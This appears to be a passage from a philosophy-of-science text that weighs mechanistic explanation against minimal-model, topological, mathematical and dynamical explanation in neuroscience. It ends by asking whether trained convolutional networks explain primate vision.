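The last column shows that a neuron can fire so slowly because it spends most of its time moving slowly past where its resting state used to be. A smooth curve generally looks like a parabola close to its lowest point, so the channels affect this slow stretch only through a few constants. Two neurons may need different currents to start firing and run at different speeds, but just above the current at which each starts firing, its rate rises with the square root of the extra current. At higher currents the approximation fails, and the differences between their channels matter again.

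### Changing the question

Ross argues that this model fails the 3M constraint. The variable r represents a stimulus to the neuron, not one of its parts, and θ represents the state of the whole cell. The equation describes only how the cell's behaviour depends on an input, and Craver himself has called models of that kind black boxes.

A mechanist could answer that θ at least tracks an activity, the rise and fall of the membrane's voltage. This might satisfy 3M on Kaplan's weak reading. But the activities that produce a given value of θ differ from cell to cell, because the channels differ. So if θ maps onto a mechanism at all, it maps onto a different one in each kind of neuron.

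Ross accepts that the equation alone could merely describe how class I neurons fire. For her, the explanation also includes the steps that derive the equation from each detailed model. Mechanistic explanations usually address why a phenomenon occurs in a particular case. Ross's explanation addresses what Batterman treats as a separate question, why the phenomenon occurs in many different cases. A rat neuron's channels explain why that neuron starts firing at a low rate, but they cannot explain why a crab neuron with other channels does the same.

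Kaplan and Craver had called the appearance of one pattern in many systems "merely suggestive" because, in their view, it only shows that there are more phenomena to explain. Ross treats the shared pattern itself as the phenomenon. A mechanist could try to explain it by listing a mechanism for each kind of neuron. The list would imply that all these neurons start firing at a low rate, but their agreement would still look like a coincidence, whereas Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem explains why they agree.

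### What the systems have in common

Critics of Batterman and Rice think that minimal models explain in a more ordinary way, by representing features that the systems share. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope, Povich points out, because they are all roughly round. A model of a sphere explains this because it represents their shape correctly. We don't first need to know why an object's colour makes no difference to rolling, or why fruit and bowling balls are both round. Povich argues that the lattice gas similarly explains how fluids flow because it correctly represents the three features they share, and that renormalization is how physicists discover that these are the features that matter.

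Povich also doubts that renormalization can answer Batterman and Rice's questions. It can show that a detail is irrelevant without showing why. For example, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing that it is irrelevant doesn't tell us why. Renormalization also doesn't explain why a liquid crystal has a preferred direction and water doesn't. Physicists learned by studying those materials that it is because the particles in liquid crystals are often rod-shaped. If an explanation failed whenever it relied on something that itself needs explaining, almost no explanation would succeed.

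The philosopher Marc Lange raised similar objections in 2015. He added that if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to one universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, which no physicist believes. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers that Lange has misunderstood what they want to explain. Renormalization explains why many systems, including the lattice gas, flow alike, whereas the lattice gas alone doesn't explain how water flows. The renormalization explanation gives engineers a reason to trust the lattice gas as a stand-in for water.

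This reply deals with the asymmetry but not with Povich's comparison. Roundness also explains a pattern, that apples and bowling balls both roll. Similarly, in all Class I neurons the resting state and threshold merge on a loop as the current rises, and the canonical model would explain nothing about a neuron that lacked this feature. So Povich seems right that a minimal model must represent something true of every system it explains. The theorem also shows that, near the start of firing, almost nothing else about the neuron affects the shape of the response.

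But this doesn't rescue the 3M constraint, because the shared feature is not a part of the neuron or something a part does. Povich thinks Batterman and Rice are probably right that mechanistic accounts cannot handle their models. He requires only that an explanation represent something the phenomenon depends on, and the dependence can be non-causal. His example, taken from Juha Saatsi and Mark Pexton, is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass. In one derivation, the rate grows as mass to the power d/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions the body fills. The exponent is 3/4 for a three-dimensional animal and would be 2/3 for a two-dimensional one, but nobody could intervene on an animal to change how many dimensions it has.

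### Patterns of connection

A **topological explanation** appeals to the pattern of connections in a system, whatever the connected parts are. Philippe Huneman, Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Kostić have all defended such explanations. Ross distinguishes them from her own example, the canonical model, which explains because it leaves out details that don't matter, not because neurons form a network with certain properties.

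A network of 1,000 nodes with 10 links each can be wired as a ring or at random. In the ring, each node links to the five nearest nodes on either side. A signal reaches only 30 other nodes within three steps, and it needs 100 steps to reach the node directly opposite, which is 500 places away. The average distance between two nodes is about 50 steps. In the random network, each node links to 10 others chosen by chance. A signal reaches 10 other nodes in one step, nearly 100 within two, and more than half of the network within three, so the average distance is only about 3 steps.

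If each step takes the same time, this explains why news, a disease or an electrical signal spreads much faster through the random network. It also lets us answer Woodward's "what if" questions. Adding a single link between opposite points of the ring would shorten the trip between them from 100 steps to 1. Replacing a node with another kind of thing would change nothing, as long as the replacement passed signals on in the same way.

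Neuroscientists often model the brain as a network for this reason. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, observe that the identity of the nodes and links matters less in such models because the properties of interest are statistical. They ask how far this holds for brains, which contain many types of excitatory and inhibitory cells. Standard models treat all nodes as alike, which can mislead at scales where the nodes themselves process information. The models also tend to omit the direction and travel time of signals.

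The delays alone could reverse the comparison between the two networks. Suppose a signal takes 1 millisecond to cross each short link in the ring and 20 milliseconds for each long link in the random network. The average trip then takes 50 milliseconds in the ring and 60 in the random network. Khalifa and colleagues propose judging how well different explanations fit together by how much they jointly add to understanding. By that standard, the pattern of links and the delays belong in the same account, because working out when a signal will arrive requires both.

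### What the links stand for

Craver and other mechanists object that a network's pattern explains how the system behaves only if the links stand for causal relations. Neuroscientists often draw a link between two brain areas because their activity is correlated. Suppose that area A drives both B and C, and that its activity has a correlation of 0.9 with the activity of each. If nothing else connects B and C, the correlation between them will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A researcher who draws a link wherever the correlation exceeds 0.5 will link B to C, even though no signal travels between them and silencing B won't affect C, so a short path through such a network doesn't explain why signals arrive quickly.

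A defender of topological explanation can agree that the links must represent something relevant but deny that they must represent causes. In the eighteenth century, the people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of the town's seven bridges exactly once. A map of the town with its bridges as links explains why nobody managed it, even though the links represent routes a walker could take rather than one land mass acting on another.

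So the objection holds for explanations of how signals spread, but not for every topological explanation. Where the links stand for causes, a mechanist can accept the explanation as a very abstract mechanistic one, since 3M allows variables to correspond to a mechanism's organisation. Defenders of topological explanation will answer that an average distance of 3 steps isn't any particular organisation. Many different wiring diagrams have that average, and it often doesn't depend on which node connects to which. Much of this disagreement is about words, but the two sides also differ more substantially over what modellers should look for. If the average distance explains how fast signals spread, tracing every connection may add nothing to the explanation.

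### Strawberries, bridges and knots

No one could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, and the explanation also doesn't depend on chance or laws of nature. Each time a walker enters and leaves a land mass, she uses two bridges, so only the land masses where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four land masses, one with five bridges and the others with three each. Because all four had an odd number, the walk was impossible. Closing any one bridge would have left only two land masses with an odd number and made the walk possible.

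Nearly everyone accepts that mathematics helps scientists represent causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* notes. For instance, they use it to explain why Halley's comet returns about every 75 years. Lange (2013) argues in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* that mathematics plays a different role in cases like Königsberg. In his simplest example, a mother fails every time she tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Another is the trefoil, a simple knot in a closed loop, which nobody can undo without cutting the loop.

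For Lange, a **distinctively mathematical explanation** shows that an outcome was more necessary than causal laws could make it, given certain facts that belong to the task itself. In the strawberry case, these facts are the number of strawberries, the number of children and the rule against cutting. The number 23 would not be divisible by 3 under any laws of nature. Physicists need an integral to derive the field around a charged wire, but that explanation is not distinctively mathematical, because Coulomb's law might have been different, and then the field would have been different too.

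Lange doesn't define such explanations as those that mention no causes, because some of them do. Some ordinary explanations also arguably mention none. For example, people explain why sugar dissolved by saying that it is soluble, but many philosophers deny that solubility itself causes anything.

A similar explanation applies to Networks A and B from earlier. A single unit with no hidden units before it cannot do their task of detecting disagreement. Its output would be max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). To give 0 when both inputs are 0, b must be zero or negative. To give 1 when only one input is 1, both w₁ + b and w₂ + b must equal 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is then w₁ + w₂ + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but it should be 0. Training such a unit for this task will therefore always fail, whatever the computer is made of and however long the training lasts.

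Other cases are less clear. When someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air so that they tumble, far more of them will be close to horizontal than to vertical at any moment. If every direction is equally likely, half of the sticks will be within 30 degrees of horizontal and only 13 per cent within 30 degrees of vertical, because a stick can point in many horizontal directions but only two vertical ones. Paolo Mancosu thinks this is a good example of mathematical explanation. Lange is less sure, because the explanation may depend on how the thrower and the air push the sticks. For example, if each stick spun steadily about a horizontal axis, it would be vertical as often as horizontal.

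Examples from biology require care about what the mathematics explains. Some cicadas emerge only once every 13 years. A predator whose numbers peak every 4 years would coincide with them once in 52 years, but it would coincide with 12-year cicadas every time they emerged. The arithmetic explains why a prime number of years helps cicadas avoid such predators, but explaining why cicadas have such cycles also requires an evolutionary history. The efficient-coding explanation of receptive fields likewise needed both a theorem and a process that adapts the cells.

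### Which way does the explanation run?

Lange's examples raise the same problem as the flagpole and its shadow. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, rewrite them as deductions, each with a premise about the world and a mathematical premise. The mother has 23 strawberries, and 23 is not divisible by 3, so she can't share them equally among three children. They then reverse the deduction. The mother did share her strawberries equally among three children, and 23 is not divisible by 3, so she didn't have 23 strawberries. The second deduction is just as valid and uses the same mathematics, but nobody would say that she had a different number of strawberries *because* she shared them equally.

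The other examples reverse as easily. If someone did manage to cross every bridge in a town exactly once, it follows that none or two of its land masses had an odd number of bridges, but her walk doesn't explain how the town came to be laid out. If a neural network detects disagreement, it follows that it has more than one unit, but its success isn't what gave it the others. (An engineer may have added them for the sake of success, but then the engineer's plan explains them.)

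Craver and Povich conclude that these explanations get their direction from facts about the world, such as the fact that the children's portions come out of the mother's pile. The mathematics cannot supply the direction, because one can rearrange an equation or a deduction at will. Craver and Povich do not hold that all explanations are causal. They think mathematical necessity and natural facts are two aspects of the same explanations, rather than signs of two rival kinds of explanation.

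Lange has replied that his account already excludes the reversed cases. On his view, the mother's having 23 strawberries is part of the task when we ask why she couldn't share them equally among three children, but her having shared them equally isn't part of the task when we ask why she didn't have 23. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) objects that this reply leaves unclear what makes a fact part of a task. The worry seems justified, because someone could ask, "Why did the mother who shared her strawberries equally among three children not have 23 of them?" The sharing is part of this question, but it still doesn't explain the number.

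Woodward's interventions establish the direction of explanation more simply. If the mother is given a 24th strawberry, she can share them equally, but telling her to share them equally doesn't change how many she has. The arithmetic is still needed because it shows why no change in her method would have helped. This favours Craver and Povich's view that the two aspects work together.

Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that supposedly mathematical explanations of physical facts are essentially causal. Lange (2025) rejects their arguments in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*. Among other things, he denies that his account makes every causal explanation that uses mathematics distinctively mathematical, or that he gets his results by tampering with what the explanations are meant to explain.

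Even if the direction always came from causes, this would help mechanists less than they might hope. In the strawberry case, the cause that matters is the number of strawberries. Describing the mother's hands and muscles, or how her brain controls them, would not improve the explanation of why she fails.

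## Explaining a system that cannot be taken apart

In some systems, every part affects what the system does, unlike the mother's muscles, which don't affect whether she can share out her strawberries. But no part seems to have a function of its own, because what each part does depends so heavily on the others. Some philosophers think brains are often like this, and that mechanistic explanation fails when they are.

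### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave the standard account of when one can take a system apart. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles, at 30 and 10 degrees, and the room next door has two at 20 and 0. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After several days, the whole building is close to 15.

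Simon calls a system **nearly decomposable** if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Over a short time, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, it depends on them only through some aggregate. In a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles, this aggregate is each room's average temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's temperatures. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon 1961) derives this behavior from the strengths of the interactions. In a table of these strengths with the cubicles grouped by room, all the large numbers are within the groups.

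A thin gas is almost fully decomposable, since its particles hardly affect one another. In a non-decomposable system, the interactions between components are about as strong as the interactions within each component.

Simon granted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought that many natural ones are, because complex things evolve much faster from parts that are already stable. He illustrated the value of partial success with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Simon warned that complex systems without this structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

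Bechtel and Richardson used Simon's classification to say when decomposition and localization succeed, and Zednik reconstructs their reasoning in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*. Researchers often recognise a component because its parts interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. If interactions are equally strong everywhere, no boundary stands out. Researchers can still divide the system into equal chunks, but they will struggle to say what each chunk contributes.

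Bechtel and Richardson never claimed that their strategy suits every case. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the first chapter of their book, they say that failing to localize an operation can be as revealing as succeeding. But much of neuroscience relies on the strategy. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* lists brain-damage studies and functional MRI studies among the kinds of research that assume near-decomposability.

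### Two units that grow together

The smallest system that shows the difference has two units, whose activations x and y change over time:

x' = −x + wy

y' = −y + wx

Each unit loses activation in proportion to how much it has, and gains w times the activation of the other. On its own, either unit decays to 37 per cent of its starting value in 1 unit of time. To find out what the pair does, add and subtract the equations. With s = x + y and d = x − y, they become

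s' = (w − 1)s

d' = −(w + 1)d

The difference d always decays. The sum s decays if w is less than 1 and grows if w is more than 1. The table shows how the pair changes when x starts at 1 and y at 0.

| Time | x with no connection | x and y when w = 0.1 | x and y when w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.370 and 0.037 | 0.67 and 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.138 and 0.027 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 and 0.0035 | 1.36 and 1.36 |

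Someone who had studied each unit alone would need only a small correction to predict the pair when w is 0.1, but would expect decay and see growth when w is 1.2.

We cannot localize this growth in one unit, because holding either unit at zero makes the other decay. Nor can we infer what the pair does from what each unit does by itself. But the growth is still easy to explain. When both activations are 1, each unit loses activation at a rate of 1 and gains it at a rate of 1.2. This explanation cites two parts, what each part does and how they are connected, which is all that most definitions of a mechanism require.

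The pair also decomposes exactly into its sum and its difference. These do not affect each other for any value of w, although neither is a unit.

### Silberstein and Chemero's argument

Kaplan, writing with Craver and with Bechtel, had argued in 2011 that dynamical explanations in biology explain only if they rest on mechanisms. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, reply as follows:

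1. Localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation.
2. Systems neuroscience, which studies how neurons and brain areas work together in networks, contains explanations that violate both.
3. So either mechanists must stretch their account to include explanations without localization or decomposition, or they must accept that biology contains counterexamples to it.

According to Burnston's *Getting over Atomism*, the explanations Silberstein and Chemero have in mind include those of cognitive capacities, and of schizophrenia and autism, which they class as connectivity disorders. These explanations depend essentially on the properties of a whole network and the dynamics of the activity on it. Silberstein and Chemero think that one cannot assign separate functions to the parts of such a network, because distant parts interact and the effects depend on timing and context. They accept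 that brains have parts and that decomposition sometimes works.

The disorders are stronger evidence against localization than against decomposition. If a disorder arises from how brain areas are connected, it isn't located in any single area, just as the growth isn't located in either unit. But an explanation that cites altered connections still divides the brain into areas and describes how they affect one another.

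Burnston argues that this kind of complexity refutes only what he calls **atomism**. An atomist describes what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then uses these separate functions to explain the whole. Burnston's alternative, contextualism, allows a part's function to vary with its context, including what other parts are doing. Researchers can still say what the part does in a given context. For example, a contextualist could say that each unit in the pair sustains the other when the connections are strong, whereas an atomist would describe each unit as something that decays.

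This is a good reply if a context lasts long enough for researchers to identify it. If an area's function changed from moment to moment along with everything else in the brain, researchers would need a new decomposition for each moment, and a long series of such decompositions would explain little.

### How a dynamical explanation is built

When parts interact this strongly, dynamicists start by choosing **collective variables**, quantities that summarise the state of many parts at once. One example is the relative phase of two fingers in the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model. They then look for **attractors**, states or patterns that the system approaches and returns to after a small disturbance. They also look for **bifurcations**, points at which a gradual change in some condition creates an attractor, destroys it or makes it unstable. This lets them predict what a given disturbance will do.

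The pair of units needs one change before we can apply the method, because no real unit grows for ever. Suppose each unit's influence levels off:

x' = −x + w tanh(y)

y' = −y + w tanh(x)

The function tanh(y) is close to y when y is small, but always stays between −1 and 1. The sum s is a good collective variable here because the difference between the units shrinks to zero.

While w is below 1, the only attractor is the state in which both units are at zero. A bifurcation occurs at w = 1. Above it, the zero state is unstable and two new attractors take its place. For w = 1.2, both units are at 0.79 in one attractor and at −0.79 in the other, since 1.2 × tanh(0.79) is 0.79. The pair ends up at the positive attractor if the sum is positive and at the negative one if it is negative.

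Suppose both units are at 0.79 and an experimenter briefly pushes x down. A push of 1 leaves x at −0.21 and the sum at 0.58, so both units return to 0.79. A push of 2 leaves x at −1.21 and the sum at −0.42, so both units go to −0.79 and stay there. The pair therefore retains the effect of the larger push, whereas a single unit would soon return to zero. The experimenter can predict all this from w and the sum, without following x and y separately.

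### Beer's simulated agent

In 2003 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer applied this method to a neural network that controls a simulated agent, in work that Zednik describes in detail. An object falls towards the agent, which can only move left or right. The agent should catch circles by moving under them and avoid diamonds by moving away. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find the network's weights, rather than choosing them himself. The algorithm creates many variants of a network and keeps those that do the task best.

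The network has 14 neurons. Seven receive visual input, five are interneurons, and two control movement. The activation of each neuron decays and receives input, much as in the pair of units. The agent's sideways velocity is

v = 5(m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the two motor neurons, each between 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a velocity of 2.5. With one further equation for the object's fall, 16 equations describe the whole system.

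Unexpectedly, the successful agents moved from side to side several times as the object fell before settling under it or away from it. The 16 equations describe every part of the system and every interaction exactly, but reading them does not reveal why the agent scans the object this way. Simon's argument about evolution also gives no reason to expect the network to divide neatly into parts, because the algorithm adjusted the weights of a fixed network and did not assemble it from stable parts.

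Beer divided the system into two parts, the agent (including its brain) and its environment. Each constantly affects the other, since what the agent sees changes how it moves, and how it moves changes what it sees. Philosophers call this **continuous reciprocal causation**, and some have thought it rules out mechanistic explanation. Beer dealt with it by calculating, for every position of the object relative to the agent, the velocity the agent would eventually reach if its visual input stayed the same. The resulting map showed where the agent would end up moving towards the object and where it would end up moving away.

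He then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. When the agent is moving away from the object and enters a region where its eventual velocity is towards the object, it turns round if it stays there long enough, but overshoots if it crosses the region quickly. The scanning is a particular sequence of these reversals and overshoots, and the agent treats circles and diamonds differently because the two shapes produce different maps.

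The maps also predict the effects of changes to the network. Shrinking one region in the middle of the map makes the agent avoid more objects, including some it should catch. Enlarging that region while shrinking its neighbours makes the agent catch more. Zednik adds that a faster agent should overshoot more often.

Beer also drew a separate map of what each of four interneurons contributes. The fifth interneuron seemed to play no significant role. When the object is a circle, the sum of the four maps is close to the map for the whole agent. The match is not exact, because the motor neurons do not simply add up the interneurons' outputs.

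Beer's agent is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that dynamical explanation replaces decomposition, because Beer split the system into agent and environment, and then the agent's behaviour into the contributions of its neurons. The only assumption he avoided was that either the agent or the environment could be understood without the other. His method depends on the agent's velocity getting close to its eventual value before the visual input has changed much. Zednik grants that it is an open question how well such methods will work on larger and more realistic systems.

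### The mechanists' replies

Bechtel and Abrahamsen proposed in 2010 that mechanists should combine the two approaches in what they call **dynamic mechanistic explanation**. Researchers first identify the parts, operations and organisation of a mechanism, and then use mathematics to work out how it behaves over time. Their example is the fruit fly's daily rhythm. Describing the feedback loop between the *per* gene and its protein is not enough to explain why the rhythm continues. The simplest equation for delayed feedback is

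x'(t) = −kx(t − τ)

where k is the strength of the feedback and τ the delay. Its swings die out if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if kτ is more than that. A diagram of the loop would look the same in both cases. Albert Goldbeter's 1995 model of the fly's loop showed that its feedback can sustain a steady rhythm.

This account of the fly is convincing, but biologists had already found the gene and protein by other means. It does not show what to do when nobody can identify the parts independently.

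Kaplan claims more generally that dynamical equations explain to the extent that they describe the timing of the activities in a mechanism. Timing matters more in some mechanisms than in others. A transistor in a computer passes through intermediate states when it switches, but they make little difference to what it does. In the pair of units, by contrast, the rates of loss and gain determine whether the activity persists. Kaplan's claim fits the pair and Beer's agent well, but these cases do not show that every explanatory dynamical model describes a mechanism.

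Zednik also rejects the link between Simon's classification and the limits of mechanistic explanation. Simon classified systems by how they are built. Bechtel and Richardson wanted to know which mechanisms scientists can discover and describe, which depends on the scientists' tools as well as on how the system is built. Beer's agent is non-decomposable by Simon's standard, but Beer found a way to decompose it. Zednik (2014) applies the same reasoning to systems neuroscience in *Are Systems Neuroscience Explanations Mechanistic?* He says that researchers in that field rarely rely on decomposition and localization but may discover mechanisms by other strategies.

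One of Zednik's examples is how the roundworm *C. elegans* finds the source of a chemical by sweeping its head from side to side and turning towards the higher concentration. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery evolved simulated circuits that could steer a model worm in this way. The 77 successful circuits had different connections, but all responded to rises and falls in concentration in the same basic way. Izquierdo and Beer then looked for the neurons that might do this in the real worm, starting from a map of 274 of its 302 neurons. Of the sensory and motor neurons, they kept only those that earlier experiments had linked to the behaviour. They also removed weakly connected neurons and long routes between the two groups. Two types of interneuron remained, and experiments on living worms had already implicated both. The resulting circuit steered a simulated worm realistically.

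In this case researchers knew the worm's neurons in advance, and the mathematics helped them decide which were relevant. Researchers can also use mathematics to identify operations that no single neuron performs. Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in a sentence, then applied principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of activations that vary most. The analysis revealed operations such as distinguishing singular from plural. Zednik counts these as operations of a mechanism, although each is spread across the network's hidden units rather than localized in one.

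### What the wider notion still excludes

Silberstein had anticipated that some mechanists would drop the requirements of decomposition and localization. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, his sequel to the 2013 paper, he argues that doing so makes their view too broad or even trivial. He thinks mechanistic explanation is distinctive only because it explains a whole by what composes it, and that without this it differs little from causal or dynamical explanation in general.

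Hochstein replies that decomposition and localization are methods for studying mechanisms, not features of the mechanisms themselves, so a mechanism can exist even if nobody has managed to decompose it. He also notes that many mechanists already accept that a part's function can change with context. His reply is a good reason to reject the definition Silberstein and Chemero use, but it leaves open what would not count as a mechanism.

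One candidate is a flowing liquid. Hochstein points out that swapping its molecules doesn't change the flow, whereas ion channels and neurotransmitters cannot perform each other's functions. A mechanist could therefore require a mechanism's parts to have different roles. But the two units in the pair are also interchangeable, and it would be odd to say that a connected pair becomes a mechanism only when one unit differs from the other. Without a requirement like this, almost anything with interacting parts is a mechanism, and Silberstein is right that we then learn little about a system by calling it one.

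The wider notion still excludes some models. As Franklin-Hall notes, the models that mechanists most want to exclude are "global" ones, which state what output a system gives for each input and treat the inside as a black box. The equation s' = (w − 1)s is such a model if someone offers it alone. It correctly predicts when the pair will grow, but not what happens if an experimenter cuts only the connection from x to y. The original two equations show that y then decays because it no longer receives any input, and that x eventually decays too. So the wider notion excludes the equation for the sum until someone derives it from the units and their connections.

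Mechanists who accept this also need a rule for which mathematical divisions count as divisions into parts. One can always rewrite linear equations with symmetric connections, like those of the pair, in terms of variables that do not affect one another, so finding such variables is no evidence that they are parts. It would be better evidence if an experimenter could change one variable without changing the others. The sum passes this test, since pushing both units up equally raises the sum and leaves the difference unchanged. But if the experimenter can push each unit by any chosen amount, every variable produced by the rewriting passes too. The test needs a further condition, perhaps that the variable does something in the system's normal operation that helps to explain the phenomenon.

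The remaining disagreement is about collective variables that predict a system's behaviour, including its response to disturbances, but that nobody can connect to the system's parts. Silberstein and Chemero can accept an explanation based on such variables as it stands. On Zednik's view, the explanation is not yet mechanistic, though it may become so. Someone can always write down the equations for the parts of a trained neural network, as Beer could for his system, but the derivation of the collective variables from those equations may be far too long for anyone to follow.

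## Whether neural networks explain the brain

Neuroscientists use trained neural networks as models of the brain. Using such a network to explain how a brain works is different from explaining the network itself. An engineer could fully understand a network that works unlike any brain, and a network could correspond to a brain part by part without anyone understanding either. Kaplan and Craver's 3M constraint, which requires an explanatory model to map onto a mechanism, applies directly to networks used as models of the brain. Most of the argument about this use concerns vision.

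### Comparing a network with visual cortex

Monkeys and people recognise objects with the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many V1 cells respond to edges. IT cells respond to far more complex properties, and for a long time nobody found a simple formula that predicted their responses.

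A convolutional network has a broadly similar structure. Its early layers each apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and later layers combine the results. Researchers train the network to name the object in a photograph, without using any brain recordings. They then show the same images to the network and to an animal. For each recorded cell, they fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the cell's firing rate, and test how well this sum predicts the cell's response to images not used in the fitting.

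*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) reviews the results. In macaques, a layer near the top of the network accounted for about half the variance in the responses of IT cells. A middle layer fitted V4 best and early layers fitted V1 best, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas.

Networks A and B, which detect disagreement by different methods, show one way a moderate fit can arise. Suppose B is the brain and A is the model.

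| Inputs | A's h₁ | A's h₂ | B's h₁ | Best prediction of B's h₁ from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best weighted sum of A's h₁ and h₂ is 0.5h₁ − h₂. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, compared with 0.75 for always guessing the average, so it accounts for a third of the variance. But this sum is exactly half of A's output, so A predicts B to this extent because both networks do the same task, not because they do it the same way.

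A shared task is probably not the whole reason the network predicts responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cao and Yamins point out that models given each object's correct category predicted IT responses less well than the network did.

### Brains do not match neuron for neuron either

Cao and Yamins propose a revised constraint called 3M++. It first requires that the model can be run. Given the same kind of input as the animal, the model must perform the task on new examples and predict the animal's behaviour. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails this requirement because it could not recognise anything from pixels.

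The other requirement is a mapping, which on a strict reading of 3M should pair each unit in the network with one neuron. But no two monkeys' brains correspond neuron for neuron, because cells in the higher visual areas depend heavily on experience. Even the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two, according to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025). Neuroscientists still speak of V4 as one area that all macaques have. Cao and Yamins conclude that a model should map onto a brain using only the transformations that researchers need to map one brain onto another, a standard they call **transform similarity**.

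For V4 and IT, they provisionally accept linear maps:

n(x) ≈ a₁m₁(x) + a₂m₂(x) + …

Here n(x) is one neuron's response to image x, and m₁(x), m₂(x) and so on are the responses of neurons in the same area of another animal's brain. Each weight, a₁, a₂ and so on, is the same for every image. Suppose one monkey has a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs, and another has one neuron for cats and one for dogs. Weights of 1 and 1 then match the first monkey's neuron to the sum of the second monkey's two. To compare a network with a monkey, researchers use the activations of one network layer in place of the second animal's neural responses.

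Cao and Yamins choose linear maps for two main reasons. Under such maps, V4 in one macaque is much more like V4 in another than like IT in the same animal. Also, if an invertible linear map connects two areas, a later stage could read the same categories from a weighted sum of either area's responses. Comparing animals also sets a fair upper limit for the network's accuracy. The network's predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with IT responses, but even one macaque's IT predicts another's with a correlation of only about 0.8.

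The revised constraint still excludes many models. A network with a single, enormous hidden layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes, but mapping it onto the visual pathway would take a transformation very different from any that maps one monkey's visual pathway onto another's. A seven-layer network that reproduces the output of one nerve cell also fails, because its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. The Gabor model of V1 satisfies the constraint, even though none of the four quantities in its formula stands for a cell, because Cao and Yamins map the output of each Gabor filter onto a cell's firing rate.

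They conclude that some convolutional networks are abstract mechanistic models of the ventral pathway. They add that the networks are imperfect and that better ones will probably need feedback connections.

### Only as strict as the transformations allowed

Suppose researchers compared networks using a slightly richer map, one that can set negative totals to zero. The map could compute B's h₁ perfectly from the raw inputs, as max(0, x₁ − x₂). B's input layer would then count as a match for its hidden layer, because the map itself would perform the computation that the hidden layer adds. A mapping criterion is therefore less strict when it allows more transformations.

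Linear maps may already be too permissive. Cao and Yamins themselves note that a linear transformation of a set of Gabor filters need not contain any Gabor filters, whereas V1 reliably contains cells that act like them. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested linear maps in cases where the right network was known. AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, predicted another AlexNet no better than it predicted brain recordings. Linear maps could identify the right network reasonably well under ideal conditions, but the results varied with the network and the images.

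Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Some networks already meet this standard. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short video clips. Under linear maps, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. This measure probably no longer separates good models from better ones, since a network can hardly be more like a human brain than another human brain is, and models with very different designs and training scored about equally.

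Höfling and colleagues therefore added a test. Activity in one person's V1 predicts some of another person's visual areas well and others badly, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A model of V1 should have the same profile. None of the models matched the human profile as closely as people match one another, and the family of models with the highest overall scores did badly for most areas. With linear maps, those models predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, which counts against them as models of V1 because the higher areas respond to more complex features.

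Better performance on the task does not close the gap either. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that as networks have reached or passed human accuracy, their fit to primate vision has levelled off and in some cases worsened.

### Different measures pick out different mechanisms

Another common method, **representational similarity analysis**, compares a network with the brain without mapping units onto neurons. Researchers measure how different a brain area's responses are for every pair of images, do the same for a layer of the network, and check whether the two tables of differences agree. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure difference.

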